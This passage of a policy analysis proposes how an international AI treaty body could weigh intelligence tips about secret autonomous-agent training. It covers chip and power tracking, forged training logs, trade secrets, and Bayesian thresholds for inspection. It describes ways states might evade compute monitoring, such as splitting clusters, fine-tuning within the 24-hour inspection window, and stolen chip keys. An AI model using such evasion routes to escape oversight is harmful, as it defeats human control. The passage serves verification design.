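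The draft would also make the inspectors' records useful to an attacker. Governments would move their larger groups of AI chips to declared sites and give the technical body an updated list of locations and quantities at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because chips gathered in this way are easier to watch and disable. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, another state could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. They hope that governments would wait for the council's ruling first, but accept that no agreement can guarantee this. Once they filed their first lists, China and the United States would therefore share Iran's fear that inspections could guide an attack.

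### What intelligence could reveal

A government secretly trying to build autonomous agents (AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) would need chips, electricity and skilled people. An intelligence agency can look for all three.

Chip purchases are probably the best lead. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so an agency could compare what they shipped with what buyers declared, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth media. It could also trace payments for chips and other data centre equipment to a hidden buyer. But millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024 without any central record, so the agency's accounts would have a large gap from the start.

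Electricity use is a weaker clue. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, draws about 130 megawatts. But a government could divide the chips among 20 sites and train one model across all of them. Each site would then draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a government could hide a cluster inside an ordinary one. Satellite photographs are unlikely to show whether the computers in a building are for AI. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

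Staff can also reveal a secret programme. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. An agency might notice if several of them left their jobs for the same obscure institute, and one of them might talk. Many people may know about a large project: Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect this number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could leak.

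These clues show that someone is running a large AI project, but not that it aims to build autonomous agents, since training a medical model also takes chips, power and engineers. Internal messages could reveal the aim, because managers have to tell their staff what to build. Code and training records could reveal more, such as which tasks the model practised and how long it worked without help. A log of a model repeatedly operating a computer by itself for hours would be hard to explain as medical research.

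The programme might need little hardware if it started from a model that anyone can download. The draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ arithmetic operations. By its authors' figures, 16 H100s can perform a tenth of that in about a week. At the same rate per chip, 5,000 H100s would reach the limit in about six hours. A government could therefore exceed the limit and finish the training within the 24 hours it had to admit inspectors. The trained model would be a file that it could copy elsewhere.

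### Why a training log is weaker evidence than uranium

If a supplying state gave inspectors such a log, they would have to decide whether it was real. At Turquzabad, the IAEA took environmental samples to avoid relying on the supplier, but inspectors could not do this for a training log. Baker points out that uranium is rare and emits radiation. A log is only text, so a copy is identical to the original, anyone can alter it, and nothing in it proves which building it came from.

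AI also makes forgery much easier. The IAEA argued that the Iran file was too large and complex to be a likely forgery, which was reasonable when people had to write every page. A forger can now use AI to produce thousands of pages of consistent code, messages and test results, so length and detail are much weaker evidence that a file is genuine. An accused state can also dismiss a genuine file as AI-generated, and other governments may find that claim easier to believe than Iran's complaint about missing stamps.

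Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe repeating random parts of a training run on trusted chips to see whether the results roughly match the record. They intend this for work that a developer declares, but inspectors could try it on leaked files if these included the training data and saved versions of the model. A match would be good evidence that someone had done the training, but it would not show who, because whoever supplied the files could, with enough chips, have trained the model and attributed it to the accused state. Inspectors would also need further tests to catch a forged record of training that never happened.

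A chip's digital signature could help show where AI work was done. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a secret key that can sign a record of the model and code they ran. If inspectors had a signed record and then found the chip that signed it in the accused state's building, that state would have to explain the match. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure against the most capable states, and anyone who stole a chip's key could use it to sign false records. A government with a hidden programme would also have good reason to leave the signing switched off.

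Even a genuine log may be hard to interpret. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspection procedures dating from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. A training method that alarmed analysts when they obtained the log could have become ordinary commercial practice by the time governments met to discuss it.

### Trade secrets and interested suppliers

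An IAEA inspector can measure uranium without learning how to design a warhead, but an AI inspector may have to read a program's code to find out what it does. That code is often what the developer most wants to protect. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it, too, might have exposed proprietary information.

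Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine code and training data under supervision, but not take any data away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually examine the material instead, because someone could wipe their memory afterwards. Either method could reassure a developer that wanted to cooperate. If a developer refused, inspectors could conclude very little, because even an innocent company has good commercial reasons to keep its code from outsiders.

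Companies might worry about the inspectors themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI monitoring body might therefore have to borrow engineers from governments or companies, as UNSCOM borrowed photo interpreters. These engineers would return to their employers knowing what a competitor was doing.

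The main suppliers of intelligence would also have a commercial interest in the result of inspections. The United States and China have powerful intelligence agencies and are home to most of the leading AI developers. If a tip from one country closed a data centre in the other, the first country's companies could benefit even if the tip was false. Inspectors would find it hard to ignore either country's intelligence, because few other governments would know as much.

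Companies hold much of the evidence. Chipmakers know who bought their chips, cloud companies know who rented computing power, and developers keep the training records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would use export data and information from cloud services. Krawec proposes that developers voluntarily report incidents and safety test results. A company could also report suspicions about a competitor, but it would have a motive to exaggerate them.

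UNSCOM approached companies through their governments. This would be less useful if a company were part of the suspected programme and its government wanted to protect it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues plan for a case in which a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive inspectors together.

### What inspectors could still measure

Large AI projects still depend on machines that inspectors can find and count. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check each chip's identity, install cameras to make sure nobody removes it, and compare a building's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues would also track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

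A treaty can make these measurements enough to prove a violation. The draft agreement would require governments to declare any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. If a tip led inspectors to an undeclared building with 5,000 chips, they would have found a violation without reading any code or trusting the source of the tip. The draft would also presume that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove its purpose.

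Counting chips is probably the best protection against forged logs, because a forger cannot plant thousands of chips in another country's building. But governments would first have to agree to declare their chips, and the accused state might still move them before inspectors arrived.

Physical checks reveal much less about what declared chips are doing. Power readings may show whether a data centre is training a model or running one, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider them too coarse to check compliance with rules that allow some kinds of training and forbid others. Hardware limits also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a model that needed 10,000 chips to train in 2022 could be trained with about 1,000 two years later.

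A government could also use an existing model as an autonomous agent, with no new training to detect. From outside the data centre, this might look much like answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

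One physical measure could restrict the software without anyone having to read it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in small groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras. The slow links would make a large secret training run very inefficient, but they would not stop an already trained autonomous agent, which could send its instructions over them as text.

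## A procedure for an AI monitoring body to use classified information

An AI monitoring body should decide how it will handle secret tips before it receives one. Boatner found that the United Nations had no clear rules for most of its dealings with intelligence, so officials had to laboriously work out a procedure for each case. UNSCOM also improvised, and its staff had to defend their arrangements during a scandal. The procedure proposed below is not in any treaty. It draws on the experience of inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and on how courts and sanctions committees have used secret evidence.

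To illustrate each step, suppose a treaty requires governments to declare their large groups of AI chips and bans them from training autonomous agents beyond a set level. One government tells the monitoring body that a rival is training such agents at a secret site, and offers a dossier of training logs, internal messages and photographs.

### Authority in the treaty

The body would have no spies of its own, so it would need explicit permission to receive the dossier and act on it.

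According to *Article IV*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty banning nuclear tests lets members use information from their own national technical means, such as satellites, as evidence. They must have obtained it in a way consistent with general principles of international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. Members' equal right of verification covers only the treaty's international measures, so countries without satellites have no right to see the photographs that other countries may use as evidence.

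Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse a challenge inspection. An AI treaty would need a similar rule on access and a rule on intelligence tips, because tips and access are of little use without each other.

The test-ban wording is also too narrow for AI. "Technical means" covers satellites and sensors, but training logs and internal messages would probably come from an informant or a hacked computer, and both methods are hard to reconcile with respect for sovereignty. In practice, governments have worried more about whether such material is true than about how it was obtained. Chesterman notes that critics of the "stolen laptop" from Iran challenged its credibility, not its admissibility. Some people even suggested that proof of a real theft would help, because it would show that the contents were not made up.

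An AI treaty could likewise let the body consider information regardless of how the supplying state obtained it. This would be better than excluding information obtained by spying, as long as the treaty also forbids the body from asking anyone to steal anything. Some governments might refuse to sign a treaty that seemed to reward spying on its members. But if the treaty excluded such information, suppliers would withhold their best material or lie about where it came from.

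The treaty should settle the confidentiality rules before the monitoring body receives any intelligence. American law, as Chesterman described it in 2006, required the president to certify, before intelligence was shared with the United Nations, that procedures were in place to protect sources and methods. The president could waive this requirement in the national interest, but a new organisation should not have to depend on waivers from the country likely to be its main supplier of intelligence.

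### A small intake office

A handful of people should receive all secret material. Boatner doubted a large organisation could keep secrets for long, but thought a supplier could sometimes safely tell one or two people in person. Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, drew similar lessons from about three years as a British member of UNSCOM's commission. He thought an organisation that could not meet every standard for handling intelligence should above all avoid leaks. He also wanted inspectors to know exactly when they were holding special information, so they would not repeat it by accident.

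The office should employ analysts but no intelligence collectors. Boatner thought that any international organisation that needs intelligence also needs its own analysts, to give its leaders a view that supplements those of national governments. Even analysts can make governments nervous. In 2000 a reform panel proposed a unit to analyse information for the United Nations, and Chesterman writes that the idea had no chance once someone called it a "CIA for the UN". The secretary-general later proposed a unit half the size, but that proposal also failed. An AI body would have a better chance of getting its office if governments agreed to it in the original treaty.

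Hatt recommended that the organisation pay its analysts itself if possible, so that they know whom they work for. He expected them to keep informal links with their old agencies, which he thought could be useful for getting updates, but he wanted managers to take their national loyalties into account. Paying AI engineers would be expensive, but borrowed staff would expose the monitoring body to the accusation that damaged UNSCOM.

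A legal rule against taking orders from a government would not be enough. At the Special Court for Sierra Leone, defence lawyers argued that the chief investigator's close relationship with the FBI had compromised the prosecutor's independence. The judges rejected this argument because the lawyers had not shown a "master-servant" relationship. Chesterman considered this burden of proof unusually high and argued that international courts should avoid even the impression of an improper relationship. An AI body could require its analysts to disclose their past employers, and could keep them off cases involving those employers or their competitors.

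The intake office should also see the full documents and pass on only summaries to most of the staff. A summary protects the source and is easier to share, but a body that receives only a summary has to trust the supplier's reading of the original. In the Niger case, the CIA's English translation left out the mistakes that showed the documents were forged.

Some suppliers will refuse to leave a copy. The office could then read the file in the supplier's presence and record its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the supplier later released the file, the office could confirm that it was the same one. The supplier could also leave a sealed copy to be opened only with its consent. A UN inquiry into Darfur offers a loose precedent. It compiled a list of 51 suspects, and the secretary-general apparently passed the sealed list to the International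 Criminal Court's prosecutor without opening it.

### Where the dossier came from, and who gains

Before anyone judges the contents, the office should record who supplied the dossier, when, in what form, and who had handled it. It should ask whether the supplier's own agency collected the material, whether another government has the same source, what the supplier has left out, and what the source and the supplier stand to gain. According to E-IR, an international relations website, Curveball's desire to see Saddam Hussein's regime fall motivated his false reports on Iraq, and his claims became more dangerous because other governments relied on a partner to vet him.

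In the hypothetical case, the supplier would have a commercial interest in the accusation and might refuse to answer some questions. The office should record each refusal and give the dossier less weight.

Many governments will want to know who made the accusation. Naming the supplier would help them judge its motives and might discourage frivolous tips. But it could endanger an informant, since the accused state would know which foreign agency to investigate, and a small supplier country might fear retaliation. The body should normally keep the supplier's name from the accused state and the public. Its director and a few independent reviewers should always know the name, because they can't check the supplier's interests without it.

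The record should grade public information on the same scale as secret information. Chesterman warns that officials with little experience of intelligence tend to overvalue anything stamped "secret" and undervalue open sources. A customs record may be stronger evidence of where a shipment of chips went than an intercepted conversation about it.

### Testing whether the files are genuine

Hatt wanted inspectors to follow ordinary scientific practice even with sensitive information. They would use peer review, have different laboratories analyse the same samples, and include scientists from a range of countries, among them the five permanent members of the Security Council. An AI body could give the training logs to two or three teams working separately, without telling them what the supplier thinks the logs prove. The teams would look for contradictions, check any signatures from the chips,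 and repeat part of the training if the files allowed it. Each extra team would make a leak more likely, so the body should use several teams only for files that matter to a decision.

A fresh assessment can be more useful than extra material. Australia's intelligence agencies had similar information on Iraq to the American and British agencies, but less of it. According to Chesterman, their assessments were more cautious and closer to the truth, including on uranium from Niger and mobile biological laboratories. This is only one case, and Australia joined the invasion anyway, but it suggests that an inspectorate can judge a supplier's intelligence sensibly without seeing all of it.

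Even good technical teams will catch only some forgeries, as the CIA's test of its altered firing set showed. The teams should therefore report only whether they found signs of forgery, and should not call a file authentic merely because it passed their tests.

### What independent corroboration adds

The body next looks for evidence that does not depend on the supplier of the intelligence. In the invented case, it could compare the site's electricity use with what its declared equipment needs, and look for chips that left the factory but never appeared in a declaration.

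Suppose that before the tip, the body thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a secret site like this one existed. It estimates that the supplier would produce such a dossier with probability 0.5 if the site existed and 0.05 if it did not. In 2,000 similar cases, the 100 with a real site would produce 50 dossiers and the 1,900 without one would produce 95. The dossier would therefore be right in 50 of 145 cases, or about 34 per cent.

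The body then finds a discrepancy in the power and chip records. It expects to see one with probability 0.8 if there is a secret site and 0.1 if there is not. Discrepancies can occur without a secret site because meters fail and companies make paperwork mistakes. Of the 50 correct dossiers, 40 would come with a discrepancy, compared with nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so the chance that the site exists rises to about 81 per cent. If the body had looked and found no discrepancy, the chance would have fallen to about 10 per cent.

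The same calculation is easier with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 19. The dossier multiplies them by 10 (0.5 divided by 0.05) and the discrepancy by another 8, giving 80 to 19.

A less reliable supplier changes the results a great deal. The second column below assumes a 0.25 probability that the supplier would produce a dossier even if there were no site.

| Evidence | False-dossier rate 0.05 | False-dossier rate 0.25 |
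|---|---|---|
| Dossier alone | 34% | 10% |
| Dossier and a discrepancy | 81% | 46% |
| Dossier and no discrepancy | 10% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and a real body would have only rough estimates. It should still write them down before reading the dossier, because people who have read a vivid one can convince themselves that they were suspicious all along. Writing them down would also show which estimate matters most. Here, even after accounting for the discrepancy, whether the site probably exists depends on how the disagreement about the supplier is resolved.

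The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a second, equally reliable agency sent a similar dossier from its own source, the chance would rise from 34 to 84 per cent, but it should stay at 34 per cent if that agency was merely repeating what the first one's informant said. The discrepancy in electricity use may not be independent of the dossier either. An agency might already have noticed it at an innocent factory and based its suspicions on it, in which case the monitoring body would count the same evidence twice.

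The best protection is to collect the measurements before any tip arrives. Boatner recommended that international organisations routinely ask every member for basic information, because the same facts can become sensitive once a crisis begins. She was thinking mainly of information about ports, roads and hospitals for use in relief operations. An AI monitoring body could collect electricity and chip records from all its members every few months. It could then check a tip against records the accused state had already supplied, without alerting that state.

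### Deciding to inspect

An inspection needs less evidence than an accusation because an innocent state can recover from an unnecessary visit. If governments consider missing a real site five times as bad as inspecting an innocent one, they should inspect whenever the chance of a real site is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. The better supplier's dossier would justify a visit by itself, but the less reliable supplier's would do so only when combined with the discrepancy.

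If they think a false public accusation is ten times as bad as failing to announce a real violation, they should require a probability of at least 91 per cent before making a finding. Even the better supplier's dossier and the discrepancy together would fall short of this, so inspectors would have to find evidence at the site.

The monitoring body could respond to weaker tips with milder measures. The test-ban treaty obliges members to consult on any matter that one of them raises about carrying it out, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs at certain missile bases and display the missiles. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view for 12 hours, presumably so that satellites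 could photograph it. A state accused of secret AI training could let the body read a building's power meter for a week. This would be less intrusive than a visit, but it would give a guilty state time to move its chips.

Either the monitoring body's director or its council could order an inspection. A director can act within hours, without explaining the source to dozens of governments. But a director who acts alone may lack support when the accused state refuses, and Hatt thought UNSCOM worked less and less well after the Security Council openly split. A council vote would give an inspection more authority, but members might leak the tip or protect an ally. They might also protect themselves if they had a veto like the one in the AI treaty drafted in 2025.

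A workable compromise is to let the director order the inspection and give the council a day to stop it by a large majority. No single power could then block a visit, although a few inspections would rest on weak tips. The UN committee that froze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda used a form of this approach, adding a name to its list unless a member objected within 48 hours, later extended to five days. Chesterman found that members without a national interest in a case had little incentive to object and could judge it only if they had their own intelligence. Counting silence as agreement is dangerous when it can freeze someone's money indefinitely, but it is more acceptable for an inspection, which may clear the accused.

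The order should list what inspectors may look for and every device they may bring. Hatt believed that UNSCOM did best when it kept most closely to its mandate, because even a government that cheats on one agreement keeps its rights in other matters. At an AI site, inspectors could count chips and examine training records, but they would have no reason to copy a company's customer list.

### Giving the accused state a chance to answer

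Secret evidence is hardest on the people it is used against when they cannot see it. By the end of 2005, the al-Qaeda committee had frozen the assets of 347 people and 119 organisations. Until that year, governments did not have to give the committee a formal statement of their case. The statements then averaged about a page and a half, but one request to list 74 people justified them all in a single paragraph. A European court observed that the people concerned had no opportunity to answer facts that the accusing state had classified.

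Getting off the list depended more on political support than on evidence. The committee adopted formal rules for removing names in November 2002, and it removed only two people between then and December 2005. One was a British citizen and the other lived in Germany, and the British and German governments had lobbied hard for them. An AI monitoring body that relied on private diplomacy would probably favor countries with powerful allies in a similar way.

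The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a better rule, which let its prosecutor accept confidential information solely to find new evidence. The prosecutor could not reveal the information or its origin without the supplier's consent. If the prosecutor wanted to use the information itself at trial, the defence had to see it first. Louise Arbour, the chief prosecutor, said that the rule was the only way to get military intelligence from anyone. But she found that it caused difficulties once trials began, because the prosecutor could not use some of the information and the rule could limit the rights of the defence.

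An AI body could ask each supplier whether it was offering its dossier as a lead or as evidence. The body could use a lead to decide where to look but could never cite it against the accused state. If the dossier was offered as evidence, the accused state would receive copies before the council saw it. This would avoid the argument over the Iranian documents that officials could read but not keep. The body would be unable to use some strong evidence, but it could still visit the site and gather its own.

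A lead kept secret from the accused may contain something that helps its defence. At the Yugoslav tribunal, intelligence that emerged later helped the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić win a much shorter sentence on appeal. The supplier should have to hand over anything it knows that helps the accused state. An independent reviewer with access to the whole file should check whether the summary given to that state is fair. Denmark proposed an ombudsman for the al-Qaeda sanctions list, and Switzerland supported a panel with members from the accusing and challenging states. The accused state might distrust a reviewer it did not choose and who could not tell it everything, but having such a reviewer is better than having nobody argue its side.

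If a supplier refuses to release a document, the body could adapt the International Criminal Court's procedure. The court first tries to agree with the state on a narrower request or special protection for the document. A state that still refuses must normally give specific reasons, and the judges may draw conclusions from the refusal. The AI body could likewise treat a poorly explained refusal as a reason to doubt the dossier.

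The accused state should have to open the site quickly, because someone can copy or delete a trained model in minutes, but it should have longer to explain what inspectors find. Finding old records and the engineers who understand them takes longer, and Hatt warned that even a cooperative government cannot always produce key staff at short notice. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons in 1991, which Hatt considered unrealistic. He thought two or three months would have been better. After the 15-day deadline passed, inspectors found it harder to impose sensible deadlines. Two or three months would also be reasonable for a written answer about a complex training run.

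### Reporting, and a limit on public findings

The monitoring body should write an internal report with full references, so that reviewers can trace each claim to its source, and a second report for governments that can leave the sources out. UNMOVIC did something like this with its unresolved questions about Iraq. Its staff first wrote an internal paper on about 100 issues, with references to a database of roughly a million entries, some of them confidential. They then grouped the issues into 29 clusters for a second document.

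When UNMOVIC published a history of Iraq's weapons programmes in 2007, it removed information that could help someone build weapons and information it had to keep confidential, according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007). An AI body should also leave out training methods that others could copy. Because of the attacks on Iran, it should be equally careful with the exact locations of chips. These omissions would make its conclusions harder for outsiders to check, so the independent reviewers should confirm that the meaning has not changed.

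Reports should keep measurements, the accused state's answers and intelligence separate. When Powell addressed the Security Council in 2003, Chesterman writes, his audience took the intelligence he presented as evidence. The burden of proof shifted from Iraq, which was supposed to account for its weapons, to the United States, which now had to show that they existed. Hatt also warned inspectors against exaggerating a threat or their own confidence to influence politicians, because readers then start to correct for it.

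The supplier should learn the result from the report that goes to all members, as under UNMOVIC's one-way rule. Some of the supplier's mistakes may then go uncorrected. The body could still allow written questions needed to understand a tip, as long as it kept every exchange for the reviewers to read.

The hardest question about reporting is whether the body should ever announce a violation based on intelligence alone. A ban would protect it from errors like the Security Council's after the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004. The Council blamed the Basque group ETA the same day, although Germany and Russia wanted to add the word "reportedly". Investigators soon found that the bombers were Islamist extremists, but the Council did not correct its resolution. Chesterman also asks what would have happened if the Council had accepted Powell's case and authorised the war. Bush and Blair survived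 the embarrassment when no weapons were found, but the Council would have lost the legitimacy that was its main contribution.

The ban would also have a serious drawback. Suppose the accused state trained its forbidden agents on chips it had declared. Physical measurements might then show nothing unusual, and the estimate would stay at 34 per cent. If two more equally reliable governments then produced dossiers from independent sources, the chance of a violation would rise to about 98 per cent. That is above the 91 per cent threshold, but the ban would still prevent the body from announcing a finding.

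But the figure drops from 98 to about 63 per cent if there is a one-in-ten chance that the second and third governments are simply repeating the first. An inspectorate can seldom rule this out, so the ban is sensible even though some violations will go unannounced.

A treaty could reduce the number of such cases by creating more evidence that does not come from intelligence agencies. A group that advised UNMOVIC (2005) on monitoring chemicals faced a similar problem, because Iraq might obtain small quantities below the reporting limits. It suggested monitoring what a site was doing and relying less on fixed quantities. An AI treaty could require data centres to keep signed records of their training runs and let inspectors test the resulting models. A government that refused to produce the records would break the treaty even if the original tip was false.

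Inspectors could also speak to people at the site. Hatt thought UNSCOM had gained enormously from whistleblowers and defectors, and he advised inspectors not to assume that everyone in a hostile country was against them. The monitoring body would still have to check an engineer who approached it directly, but it could question that person itself. UNMOVIC could rarely question the sources behind the intelligence it was given.

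If none of this produced evidence, the body could report an unresolved question without alleging a violation. Governments could still decide how to respond, and Hatt thought they should not demand absolute proof of cheating before acting, because such proof was so unlikely. But an innocent state may be unable to disprove a claim about software, and could remain under suspicion for years. The question should therefore lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless new evidence appears.

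### Keeping score of the suppliers

After each case, the office should record whether the tip was right, wrong or still unresolved. It should not record a tip as wrong just because inspectors found an empty building, since the accused state may have moved the chips. It also should not count a visit as a success because inspectors found an unrelated breach, as British officials tended to do in Iraq.

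The body would need to read these records carefully, because a false-dossier rate of 0.05 does not mean that 5 per cent of a supplier's dossiers are wrong. In the example, about 66 per cent of the better supplier's dossiers are wrong, because secret sites are rare and there are many more opportunities to suspect an innocent one. For the less reliable supplier the figure is about 90 per cent. Even the better supplier would get at least nine of its first ten dossiers wrong about 9 per cent of the time by chance, so such a record would not prove that the body was dealing with the less reliable one.

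Ten clear results could take years to accumulate, so the body should start with cautious estimates. It should also keep separate records for different kinds of source, because an agency with excellent satellites may have poor informants.

Accuracy scores will not reveal selective reporting, so the office should also compare each supplier's tips with violations found in other ways. If a government with good intelligence on a friendly country did not report a violation there, the office should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since agencies do not watch every country equally closely.

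Publishing the scores would help governments judge future accusations, but it might reveal who had supplied a tip and would embarrass agencies into sharing less. The body would do better to show each supplier its own record and let the independent reviewers see them all. If a tip proved false, the body should publicly clear the accused state without naming the supplier. But if a government knowingly passed on a forgery, the body should name that government and refuse for several years to order any inspection on its word alone. Otherwise, a state that could harm a competitor's AI industry with a fake dossier would have little to lose by trying.
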